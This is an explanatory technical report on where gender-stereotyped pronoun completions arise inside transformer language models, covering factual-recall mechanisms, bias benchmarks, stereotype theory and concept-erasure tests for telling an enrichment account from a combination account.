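# Where stereotyped completions arise in transformers: in the representation of the occupation or name, or when it is combined with its context

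## Background: how a transformer completes a sentence, and the two-stage account of factual recall

A completion is stereotyped when the probability a language model gives it depends on a social association with an occupation, name or group that the text does not state. The usual example is the prompt "The nurse said that", which language models tend to continue with "she" although the prompt doesn't give the nurse's gender. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which mainly studies OpenAI's GPT-2 models, reports a next-word probability of about 22.4% for "she" and 3.1% for "he". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised "he" to 31.5% and lowered "she" to 2.4%. "Man" has definitional gender, since being male is part of what the word means. Gender is not part of the meaning of "nurse", so the preference for "she" must come from patterns in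 the training text.

It is less clear where in the model the preference arises. On the enrichment account, the association is already part of the model's internal representation of "nurse" before the model uses it in processing any later word. On the combination account, the association arises only when later parts of the network combine that representation with the rest of the sentence. Both accounts take their terms from research on how models recall facts. Much later work starts from the description in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), in which early layers add attributes to the representation of a subject and attention in later layers extracts one of them.

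### From four words to a pronoun

GPT-2, like most language models since, is a decoder-only transformer, a network that takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in GPT-2. A common word is usually one token, while the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea is four (Piet, ro, Men, nea). The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position.

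From there on the network works by addition. Every position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds two things to it: the output of its attention heads and the output of its MLP layer. If x(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, then

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a is the attention output and m the MLP output. (The full computation also rescales the vectors along the way, a detail that most analyses set aside.)

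Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, divide the work of a head into two circuits. One compares the current position with itself and all earlier positions and turns the comparison into weights A(i, j), which sum to one and fix how much position i takes from position j. The other is a matrix W that transforms whatever the head picks up. The head then adds to position i the sum

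Σⱼ A(i, j) · x(j, ℓ−1) · W

W is a fixed part of the trained network. It determines what the head outputs when it reads the vector at "nurse", and that output can differ a good deal from the vector itself.

The MLP layer, or feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers interpret it as a memory, in which each hidden unit responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector in proportion to its response. The examples that Geva and colleagues picked by hand include a unit in layer 4 of GPT-2 that contributes strongly at the name "Leonard Bernstein". Its fixed vector points towards tokens such as "violin", "rehearsal", "opera" and "composer".

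Information in such a model flows only from left to right, so the vector at "nurse" depends only on "The nurse", not on "said that". The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, "that". Since only attention heads move information between positions, any influence of "nurse" on the pronoun must pass through at least one head. This is true on both accounts, so finding a head that carries gender to the last position does not show which is correct.

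After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "that" by one more matrix and obtains a score for each token in the vocabulary, the logit z. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: p(w) is exp(z(w)) divided by the sum of exp(z(v)) over all tokens v. For two candidate words the denominator is the same and cancels, which gives the logit difference a simple form:

z(he) − z(she) = ln [ p(he) / p(she) ]

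The probabilities that Vig and colleagues report correspond to a logit difference of about −1.98 for "The nurse said that" and +2.57 for "The man said that", where a negative value favours "she". Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the difference by about 4.5.

Researchers like this measure because it lets them attribute part of the −1.98 to a particular component. The final vector is a sum, so the logit difference, ignoring the rescaling, is also a sum, with one term for each attention head and MLP layer at the last position and one for the embedding there. An MLP layer's output at "nurse" has no separate term. Its effect is included in the terms of the heads that read from "nurse" or of later components, so isolating it requires an intervention.

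### How a model recalls a fact

Geva and colleagues studied the 48-layer version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They took their prompts from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation and stops before the attribute, as in "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J, so their account describes successful recall.

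To find out where information moves, they used attention knockout. Across a band of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), they set the attention scores from the last position to chosen earlier positions to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. Then they measured how much the answer's probability fell. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in lower layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position in earlier layers than information about the subject.

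Part of the 60% loss is an artefact of GPT-style models' heavy dependence on the first position in the text, whatever word is there. In many prompts, that word belongs to the subject. When the researchers left the first position open, the largest loss from blocking the subject shrank to 40%, though the peaks stayed in the same place. When a subject has several tokens, the last one matters most. In GPT-2, blocking it typically reduced the probability by 50% to 100%, while blocking only the other subject tokens usually had little effect. Most later measurements therefore focus on the subject's last token.

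Knockout detects only information that moves directly between two positions in the chosen layers, so it can miss information that may already have reached a word in between. In the nurse prompt, gender information could pass from "nurse" to "said" in an early layer and from there to "that". Blocking a band of layers reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Geva and colleagues measured what the subject's representation contains by the time the last position reads it. They applied the model's own output step to the vector at the last subject token, as if the network ended there, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then computed the attributes rate, which is the share of these tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning the subject, excluding common words. The rate climbs through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. For the ice hockey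 player Mark Messier, layer 25 of GPT-2 still yields mostly loosely related tokens such as "Jr", "Sr" and "era", but by layer 40 the list includes "NHL", "Hockey", "Canucks" and "Oilers".

Little of this information is present in the initial embeddings. The averaged embedding of a subject's tokens has an attributes rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. To see which components add the rest, the researchers used sublayer knockout. They zeroed the output of either the MLP layers or the attention heads at the last subject token for ten consecutive layers, then measured the attributes rate at a later layer (layer 40 in GPT-2). Knocking out the early MLP layers reduced the rate by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention. GPT-J showed a similar pattern. The process by which early MLP layers add attributes at the subject's last token is called subject enrichment.

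The attributes rate counts words that co-occur with the subject, whether or not they are true of it, which matters for stereotypes. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2 yields "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand", "Bangkok" and "Buddhist", so an enriched representation holds loose associations alongside correct ones. The filter for common words, together with a minimum length of three characters, removes "he" and "she" from the count, so a high attributes rate for "nurse" would not show whether the representation favours a pronoun.

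The last step is attribute extraction. The vector at the last position already carries the relation, and attention heads there take information from the subject's representation. Geva and colleagues converted each layer's attention output at the last position into token scores, and counted an extraction event when the top token matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2, attention produced at least one extraction event in 68.2% of queries, and the MLP layers did in 31.3%. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7% for attention and 41% for the MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject, or to all the other words, lowered the attention rate in GPT-2 to between 30% and 32%.

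The heads can extract an attribute that is only faintly present in the subject's representation. At the moment of extraction, the representation ranks the right attribute about 1,000th on average in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the attention output raises it to first. Enrichment still matters for extraction. When the researchers fed the heads in upper layers a version of the subject from an early layer, before enrichment was complete, the extraction rate in GPT-2 fell by up to 50%.

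### Later tests on other models

GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021) are small by present standards, but the outline of the two-stage account has held in most of the newer models researchers have tested. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026), who work with LLaMA-3 and Qwen3 models, still treat it as the field's "canonical picture". *Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds the same two sites in every language model it covers: early layers at the entity's tokens, and middle-to-late layers at the last position. In LLaMA-3-8B, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that subject tokens contribute strongly to the last position in the middle layers when the answer draws on the subject.

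The roles of the components are less uniform across models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the experiments on 17 models. In the GPT family and most LLaMA models, early MLP layers at the last subject token dominate, as in the earlier work. In models built on Qwen, early attention at that token contributes more than the earlier work would suggest. Their methods do not fully agree on this. Causal tracing, which corrupts the subject with noise and restores single internal states, pointed to early attention in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Yet severing the attention layers where the effect was most concentrated removed only about 8% of it, while severing the corresponding MLP layers removed 84%. Only fully blocking the attention output over several layers produced the marked drop they had expected. The evidence that early layers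 at the subject's last token matter therefore looks stronger than the evidence for any one type of component.

Extraction is also more complicated than first described. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested three multilingual models and found that in two of them, XGLM and EuroLLM, late MLP layers share the extraction with attention. They also found that information from the other words did not strictly precede information from the subject. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) showed that attention heads reading the subject and heads reading the relation add separate contributions to the answer.

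### Heads that hold associations in their own weights

Up to this point one could picture the attention heads as couriers that collect an attribute which the MLP layers have deposited. A further result of Geva and colleagues complicates this picture, and it matters more for stereotypes than any other part of their work. They looked at the matrix W of each head by itself. If E is the table of embeddings, with one column for each token, then the product

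G = Eᵀ W E

has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "iPod", say, scores every possible output that the head would promote on reading the bare embedding of "iPod". In one head of layer 37 in GPT-2, the ten best scores in that row include "Apple".

For each extraction event, the researchers checked whether any head gave the correct attribute one of its ten highest scores for one of the subject's tokens. At least one head did in 30.2% of the events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2, these pairs of token and attribute are spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extract the answer for at least a tenth of all queries, and their matrices hold hundreds of such pairs.

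Some of the pairs link names, or parts of names, to nationalities. Head 9 of layer 31 maps "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish", "Hiro" to "Japanese", "von" to "German", and "oglu", an ending of many Turkish surnames, to "Turkish". These pairs contain no information about particular people. The head would also promote "Swedish" for a Sven from Ohio, and a nationality inferred from a name alone is already close to a stereotype.

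Extraction can therefore supply an association as well as read one already in the representation, which makes the combination account possible. A head whose matrix mapped "nurse" to "she" could produce the stereotyped completion even if the early layers had added nothing about gender at "nurse", provided the vector there still identified the word.

The evidence doesn't show that heads often work this way. Even when a head's weights store a mapping to an attribute, the enriched representation may also contain that attribute, and both may contribute to a given extraction. Up to half the extractions are lost when the subject is unenriched, which suggests that stored mappings are seldom enough on their own. Geva and colleagues also point out that the matrix G is an approximation, because a head in layer 31 receives a vector that 30 layers have already altered rather than a bare embedding. The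 bare embedding of a word may also already contain the association. If the embedding of "nurse" leaned female, a high score for "she" in G could come as much from the embedding as from the head.

Follow-up work suggests that the stored mappings affect what models output. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used a close variant of G to search six models, the largest being Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters, for heads that implement any of 20 relations. They then switched those heads off. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads that map countries to capitals reduced accuracy on capital-city prompts from 0.97 to 0.00, while removing randomly chosen heads reduced it only to 0.95. The losses were often smaller in the Llama-3.1 models, but for 9 of 11 relations, removing the relation's heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random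 heads did, and more than it reduced accuracy on unrelated tasks.

One of the relations Elhelo and Geva study maps nouns to pronouns, as the nurse prompt requires. They class it as linguistic, along with past tenses and comparatives, rather than as knowledge. Removing the heads that implement it reduced Pythia 12B's accuracy on the task from 0.88 to 0.46, while removing random heads reduced it only to 0.86. The heads' static scores for this relation also predicted their actual outputs on real text. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.89 when only the noun was available to the head and 0.79 when the surrounding words were available too.

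## Theory: how stereotypes differ from facts

The two-stage account of recall is based on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". The prompt "The nurse said that" also names a subject and stops before the completion, but it differs in four ways, each of which affects what an experiment can measure.

Beats Music has one owner, so Geva and colleagues could count a success whenever the top-scoring token matched the answer. Because no pronoun is the correct answer for the nurse, the stereotype is instead a shift in probability, and its size depends on the baseline. Compared with equal odds, GPT-2's logit difference of −1.98 ("he" minus "she") favours "she" by about seven to one. But Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, put the share of women among American nurses at 90%, which corresponds to a logit difference of ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.20. Compared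 with that baseline, GPT-2's logit difference is shifted slightly towards "he".

Researchers studying facts can also discard the prompts a model gets wrong, as Geva and colleagues did, but stereotyped completions have no right answer to filter by. Researchers could keep only the occupations for which the model strongly prefers one pronoun, but that would select cases by the outcome under study. It would also exclude any occupation whose representation carries an association that later layers cancel, and such cases would help distinguish the enrichment account from the combination account.

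The wording also differs, since "is owned by" names the relation that guides extraction and "said that" names no relation to gender. In the nurse example, "she" and "he" together receive only about a quarter of the probability. Gender becomes relevant only if the sentence continues with a singular pronoun, where English usually requires a choice of form. If anything at the last position directs heads towards gender, it is probably the grammatical prediction of a pronoun.

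Finally, the owner of Beats Music stays the same whatever else the sentence contains, while how strongly a model associates "nurse" with "she" depends on the context. Verbs such as "cried" and "yelled" can change the pronoun, and so can an instruction. *Prompt-based Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Cassese, Puccetti and Esuli, 2025) gave three models sentences about racial and national groups with a word missing, and compared the probabilities of a stereotyped word, a counter-stereotyped word and an unrelated one. When the prompt also asked for a word "free from stereotypes", the stereotyped word's share in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 63% to 53%, and the counter-stereotyped word's share rose from 26% to 37%. The shares moved in the same direction in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, but the stereotyped word still had the largest share in all three models.

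### Definition, statistics and stereotype

Writing on gender in language models often fails to distinguish three reasons for expecting "she". One is definitional gender, which Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) call lexical gender in their survey of 304 papers, *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*. They give "father" and "waitress" as examples, and distinguish it from social gender, the roles and traits that people attach to men and women. Definitional gender doesn't fully determine the pronoun. In "The actress said that he was late", "he" refers to someone else, so a model with perfect knowledge of English would still give "he" some probability. The distinction between definitional and social gender matters most when correcting a model, because a good edit removes the preference for "she" after "nurse" but keeps it after "actress".

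Another reason is a statistical regularity, such as the share of nurses who are women. The rate in the training text can differ from the rate in the world. Stańczak and Augenstein describe reporting bias, the tendency of texts to mention things at rates that don't match how often they happen. OntoNotes is a standard corpus for training systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Zhao and colleagues found that over 80% of the entities it mentions with a gendered pronoun are male, and that male mentions are more than twice as likely as female ones to contain a job title. A model that reproduced its training text perfectly could therefore be wrong about the workforce.

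The third is a stereotype, a belief that exaggerates the regularity or applies it where it doesn't belong. Social scientists have long disagreed about how far stereotypes do this. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) describes three positions. Economists in the tradition of Phelps and Arrow treat a stereotype as a rational estimate from group averages. A sociological tradition treats it as a false and derogatory generalisation that reflects prejudice. Social psychologists who study cognition treat it as a mental shortcut that starts from a real difference between groups and often exaggerates it.

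Bordalo and colleagues take the psychologists' side and give it a formula. People overweight the traits that distinguish a group G from a comparison group −G, even when few members of G have them. In one version of the model, the believed share of type t in G is proportional to

Pr(t | G) × [ Pr(t | G) / Pr(t | −G) ]^θ

where θ sets the strength of the distortion, and θ = 0 gives the true shares. Their example is the belief that Floridians are elderly. Only about 17% of them are over 65, but that is the age bracket in which Florida differs most from the rest of the United States.

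Under the formula with θ = 1, people believe that a 90% female profession is 99% female if half of the comparison group are women. The comparison group can matter more than the true share. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, women make up 43% of managers and 4% of construction workers, so at θ = 1 someone who compared the two would believe that 93% of managers were women. This case is extreme and its θ is arbitrary, but it shows how a true difference between groups can lead to a false belief about whether most members of a group are women.

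Evidence on the accuracy of people's stereotypes is mixed. Bordalo and colleagues quote the psychologist David Schneider's summary that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate". They cite many studies that find beliefs about race and gender roughly accurate, and others that find exaggeration or underestimation. The evidence of exaggeration is stronger for beliefs about age and politics.

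Philosophers disagree about the meaning of generics, which are sentences such as "Ducks lay eggs" that generalise without "all" or "most". Ariel Cohen, in *Think Generic!* (1999), distinguishes two readings. On the absolute reading, a generic is true if a member of the group is more likely than not to have the property. On the relative reading, it is true if members have the property more often than members of comparable groups do, so "Bulgarians are good weightlifters" can be true although few Bulgarians lift weights. The relative reading is close to Bordalo and colleagues' ratio. Sarah-Jane Leslie, in *Generics* (2008), doubts that any frequency explains which generics people accept. People accept "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although very few mosquitoes do, which she attributes to the danger of the property. Sally Haslanger argues that a generic can mislead even where the statistic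 holds, because "Women are submissive" suggests that submissiveness belongs to women's nature.

Next-word probabilities can't settle these disputes because they don't distinguish a belief about nurses from a habit of wording. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "she" 88% of the combined probability of "she" and "he", close to the 90% of nurses who are women. The completion still counts as stereotyped in this report, whether or not the association is accurate. A program that always printed the more likely pronoun would turn 88% into 100%, but that exaggeration would come from how the output is chosen, not from anything inside the network.

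### How test sets turn an association into a number

The simplest tests fill a template such as "The ___ said that" with one profession after another and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she". Researchers favour these tests for tracing and patching experiments because the result is graded. However, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, object to earlier tests with frames like "This is a man" because people seldom use words that way. They also point out that such tests fix the attribute words in advance and leave out targets of more than one word, such as "construction worker".

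Their own test set has 16,995 items. One is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with "soft" as the stereotyped option, "determined" as its opposite and "fish" as an unrelated word. American crowdworkers wrote the items, five others labelled each one, and the 83% on which at least three agreed went into the set. The stereotype score, ss, is the percentage of items in which the model prefers the stereotyped option to its opposite, averaged over target groups, and the ideal is 50. A language modelling score, lms, does the same for meaningful options against unrelated ones. A third score combines the two:

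icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

A model with an lms of 90 and an ss of 60 scores 72.

Stereotypes differ from facts by degree, but StereoSet's stereotype score ignores how strongly a model prefers one word to another. An item counts the same whether the model finds "soft" slightly more likely than "determined" or a hundred times more likely. The two words also differ in frequency. If a model preferred "soft" after "Boys tend to be more" as well, its choice would have little to do with girls. Nadeem and colleagues also hold that an unbiased model should find "Our housekeeper is a Mexican" and "Our housekeeper is an American" equally possible, but a model with accurate statistics could fail this standard of fairness. Researchers who look inside models still use StereoSet. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) does so too, and points out that StereoSet does not show where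 a model encodes a bias.

CrowS-Pairs, which Nangia, Vania and colleagues published in 2020, avoids the problem of word frequency by changing only the group named in a sentence. One sentence reads "It was a very important discovery, one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and its pair replaces "female" with "male". The score compares the probabilities the model gives to the shared words in each version. The score was designed for models that read text on both sides of a gap. In a left-to-right model, every word before "female" has the same probability in both versions, so "astrophysicist" is the only shared word whose probability can differ.

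WinoBias, a test set by Zhao and colleagues, instead tests how systems interpret pronouns. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was highly recommended", for example, a system has to decide whom "she" refers to. An unbiased system would be equally accurate whether or not the pronoun fits the occupation's usual gender. The three systems they tested scored an average of 21.1 points lower on F1, which combines precision and recall, when the pronoun didn't fit. In their neural system, the gap was 26.6 points when only knowledge of the situation could settle the reference and 13.5 points when syntax helped. Other cues in the sentence can thus partly override the association between occupation and gender.

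The stereotype labels in WinoBias come directly from labour statistics. "Salesperson", at 48% women, counts as male, while "editor", at 52%, counts as female. "Accountant", at 61%, also counts as female, whatever people believe about accountants. Labour statistics are still a reasonable guide to what systems do. Rudinger and colleagues built a similar set at the same time, with pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun. Their paper, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), reports that a system's bias for an occupation correlates with employment figures. Zhao and colleagues caution that passing the WinoBias test does not prove a system free of bias.

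The best-known criticism of these sets is *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021), which covers all of them except the plain templates. The paper found that it is often unclear what the sets measure, and that they rely on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is. This matters for locating stereotypes because, if a score partly reflects how common "soft" is, tracing that score through the network will partly find the components that track word frequency.

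### Facts that behave like stereotypes

This contrast may be overstated. Many facts are also graded and depend on context, and a model may complete a factual prompt correctly without knowing the fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model that answers "Sweden" may remember where Lindgren was born, or it may infer the country from her Swedish-sounding name. The researchers checked the 1,209 CounterFact prompts behind much of the research on recall, which GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, all completes correctly. In 510 of them, the answer may rest on a shortcut, either the form of a name or a word that the prompt suggests regardless of its subject. Only about 478 look like genuine recall. Selecting prompts that the model completes correctly therefore still lets through many completions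 that resemble stereotypes.

If the difference were only one of degree, the two-stage account should describe these shortcuts about as well as it describes recall. Saynova and colleagues tested this by examining shortcuts and recall separately. For shortcuts, they invented names, so that the model could not have memorised anything about the person, and kept predictions that ranked in the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" with "Ukraine", which is close to a stereotype, like the link from "Sven" to "Swedish". For recall, they used well-known subjects and correct answers that showed no sign of a shortcut.

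For recall, causal tracing showed a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, as earlier work had found. For shortcuts, no position was decisive, although the subject's last token mattered more than it does in ordinary text. Two Llama 2 models showed the same pattern. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the subject in GPT-2 XL, the answer's probability fell by about 80% for recall but hardly at all for shortcuts, where MLP layers at the last position appeared to produce the answer. A mixture of recall, shortcuts and guesses in roughly equal parts still produced the peak at the subject, so an average over many prompts can support the enrichment account even when most of the individual prompts do not.

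This is weaker evidence for the combination account of stereotypes than it first appears, because the shortcuts are a mixed group. Some depend on the prompt alone. For example, GPT-2 XL gives "Balo Windhair" Canadian citizenship because the phrase "has a citizenship of" tends to produce "Canada". When Saynova and colleagues split the group, blocking the subject raised the probability of these prompt-based answers and slightly lowered the probability of answers that depended on the name. Only the name-dependent answers are stereotypes about the subject, and the subject did contribute a little to them. The patterns also overlap. A small classifier given only the tracing results distinguished four kinds of completion with about 72% accuracy in GPT-2 XL, where chance is 25%, but it mistook 52 of 250 cases of recall for shortcuts.

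The comparison also changes both whether the subject is familiar and whether the completion is a fact or an association. Recall pairs a familiar subject with a fact, while the invented names pair an unfamiliar subject with an association. Neither group includes a familiar subject with an association, such as "nurse". Training can't have stored anything about Serok Nuvrome, but it could easily have stored a tendency towards "she" in the layers that process "nurse". The experiment also leaves open what happens when the prompt doesn't call for the attribute, since "a citizen of" calls for a nationality as plainly as "is owned by" calls for an owner.

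## Theory: what each account predicts, with a worked example

The preference for "she" after "The nurse said that" could enter the network at four places. The earliest is the embedding of "nurse". Chughtai and colleagues left gender out of their set of facts because they thought a first name's gender was probably a property of its tokens, as with "Michael" and "male", and unlikely to depend on subject enrichment. They did not test this, but Geva and colleagues found that single embeddings can hold a fair number of associations. In GPT-2, the best single token of each subject has an average attributes rate of 19.3%, far above the rate for the average of the subject's token embeddings. Picking the best token inflates that figure, but when an occupation is a single token, averaging cannot dilute its associations.

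The association could also enter in the early layers at the subject, where an MLP layer responds to "nurse" and adds a vector that leans towards "she". Early attention at the same position might also contribute, as Choe and colleagues found for facts in Qwen models. The enrichment account covers both the embedding and the early layers, although a bias already in the embedding is not, strictly speaking, enrichment, because no layer adds it. Knocking out the early MLP layers would not remove that bias.

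On the combination account, the association enters later, when the model combines the occupation with its context. The weights of an attention head that reads "nurse" could turn it into a preference for "she". Or the head could copy only the identity of the occupation to the last position, where a later MLP layer converts it into that preference.

The accounts differ on what the vector x(s), at the last token of subject s, contains when later positions attend to it. On the enrichment account, x(s) has a component along a gender direction that occupations share, and that component makes the model favor one pronoun. On the combination account, x(s) identifies the occupation but has no such component, and the rest of the network computes the pronoun preference from the occupation's identity.

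### A worked example

The simplest form of the enrichment account gives the logit difference D ("he" minus "she") as

D = b(c) + k(c) · g(s)

Here g(s) is the subject's gender coordinate, its position along the gender direction, with negative values for female. The other two terms depend on the context c. k(c) is how strongly the coordinate affects the choice of pronoun in that context, and b(c) is how much the context by itself favours one pronoun.

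This form follows from how a head works. A head at the last position adds A · x(s) · W, where A is its attention weight on the subject and W its fixed matrix. The model scores "he" and "she" by multiplying the final vector by two fixed vectors, u(he) and u(she), so the head contributes

A · x(s) · W · [u(he) − u(she)]

to D. The part after x(s) never changes and acts as the gender direction. The product of x(s) with that direction is g(s), and the attention weight A, which depends on the context, plays the part of k(c). A real model sums over many heads and rescales its vectors, so the formula is a simplification.

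Let g be −2 for "nurse" and +1.5 for "carpenter" (illustrative values), and let p(he) be the probability of "he" when the two pronouns are the only options.

| Context | b | k | D, nurse | D, carpenter | Gap | p(he), nurse | p(he), carpenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "said that" | 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| "cried because" | −1 | 0.4 | −1.8 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

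With "cried because", the gap between the occupations shrinks from 3.5 to 1.4, and the pronoun for the carpenter changes from "he" to "she". g is the same in both rows, but the second context gives it less weight and adds a separate shift toward "she". An interaction between subject and context in the outputs is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the bias arises late, when the model combines the occupation with the verb.

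Comparisons across contexts are safer in logits, because an interaction can appear in probabilities even when the formula has none. With k = 1 and b = −3, D is −5 for the nurse and −1.5 for the carpenter, so the gap is still 3.5. But the gap in p(he) falls from 0.70 to 0.18, because probabilities bunch together near zero.

As long as k is positive, the formula keeps the occupations in the same order in every context and changes all the gaps between them by the same factor. If one verb brought nurses and carpenters closer together but moved librarians further from both, explaining it would take at least two coordinates. The enrichment account can allow for two, so even that result would not refute it.

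It also assumes that the context comes after the subject. Earlier words can change the subject's vector and hence g. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that in four open-weight models, a date in the prompt shifts the representation at the last subject token towards that year. "In 1950, the nurse said that" might therefore start from a different g.

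### A rival that gives the same numbers

Now suppose that x(s) carries only the identity of the occupation, and that a later layer holds a table t with t(nurse) = −2 and t(carpenter) = +1.5. Then

D = b(c) + k(c) · t(s)

and every entry in the table above stays the same. No set of prompts, however large, can tell the two models apart by their outputs.

Small networks can learn either arrangement. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers to memorise random facts about 4,096 subjects. In one version, training could adjust the subjects' embeddings. In the other, the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, so the embeddings only identified the subjects and the later weights had to store the facts. Both versions reached perfect accuracy, though with 16 relations the frozen version needed vectors of at least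 512 dimensions instead of 128.

A linear map from embedding to attribute, tested on subjects left out of the fitting, was almost perfect for the version with trained embeddings and no better than chance for the version with frozen ones. The researchers then rewrote the trained embeddings to encode a new set of facts and left the MLP layer unchanged. The network answered many of the new questions without further training, so its MLP layer had learned to select an attribute from the embedding rather than store the facts itself.

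For pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues report only correlational evidence. In five language models, a linear map could recover facts from the vector at the last subject token, most accurately about 50% to 80% of the way through the layers. For facts about people, the score (1 if the right answer always ranked first) rose from 0.44 at the embedding to 0.69 at the best layer. This is consistent with the layers enriching an embedding that already carries substantial information, but it does not show that the model uses the information the map recovers.

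### A test that separates the accounts

A researcher can distinguish the accounts by removing the gender component at the subject, keeping the occupation's identity, and checking whether D changes. Suppose the removal sets every occupation's coordinate to the average of nurse and carpenter, −0.25. On the enrichment account, D after "said that" becomes 0.25 for both, so the gap of 3.5 disappears. On the combination account, the later layers still look up "nurse" and "carpenter" in their table, so D stays at −1.5 for nurse and 2.0 for carpenter.

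*LEACE* (2023) gives a method for the removal. It proves that no linear classifier can distinguish two groups better than a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same average vector. The method makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible. For a concept with two values, this removes one dimension. Most other information can survive. After LEACE removed gender from a BERT model's representations of short biographies, a classifier still identified the person's profession with 77.3% accuracy, down from 79.3%.

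The theorem can also mislead. Suppose five occupations have pure identity codes, each with a 1 in its own slot: nurse (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), secretary (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), carpenter (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), mechanic (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and librarian (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). No slot represents gender. A head with effective weights (−2, −2, 1.5, 1.5, −1) acts as a lookup table, so this is a clear case of the combination account.

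A researcher takes the average of nurse and secretary, subtracts the average of carpenter and mechanic, and gets (½, ½, −½, −½, 0) as the "gender direction". Removing each vector's component along this direction turns nurse into (¾, −¼, ¼, ¼, 0) and carpenter into (¼, ¼, ¾, −¼, 0). The head now returns −0.25 for both, so the gap disappears as the enrichment account predicts, even though the original vectors encoded only each occupation's identity.

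The researcher left the librarian out when estimating the direction. The librarian's code has no component along that direction, so after the removal the head still returns −1 and D stays at −0.5. If all five occupations had shared a real gender component, the removal would have moved the librarian's D to 0.25, like the others. A sound test therefore estimates the direction on some occupations and measures D on different ones. A decoder also needs to be tested on occupations it was not trained on, because a linear decoder with more dimensions than occupations can usually fit any labels.

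Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, score both parts of the requirement. They replace one feature of an entity's vector with its value for another entity. The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to match the other entity's, and the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. Their attributes for 799 occupations include gender bias, duty, industry and work location. By this standard, removing the gender component from "nurse" should change the pronoun but leave "hospital" as the workplace.

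Swapping the whole vector fails the second half because it replaces the nurse's identity along with her gender association. In Llama 2 7B, full-vector swaps had an average Cause and Iso score of 40.5% on the benchmark's unseen entities, compared with 60.1% for the best learned feature. In *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, full-vector swaps also failed to isolate an attribute on the task about cities, but a learned subspace in the middle layers did isolate one.

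Huang and colleagues also found that city features from the earliest layers did not carry over to unseen cities, but those from layer 8 of 32 onward did. Iso for a city's country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Some pairs of attributes, such as country and language, were hard to separate at every layer. If a model ties gender to industry as tightly, removing either from its representation of "nurse" will also alter the other.

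### How the test can mislead

Gender cannot be removed perfectly here, even in principle. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the aim as a representation that carries almost no information about the concept and as much as possible about the original. These aims conflict for occupations, because if the vector still identifies a nurse, any function that encodes the model's association between nurses and gender can recover that association. The test can only remove gender in a form that a particular class of functions could use, in practice usually linear ones.

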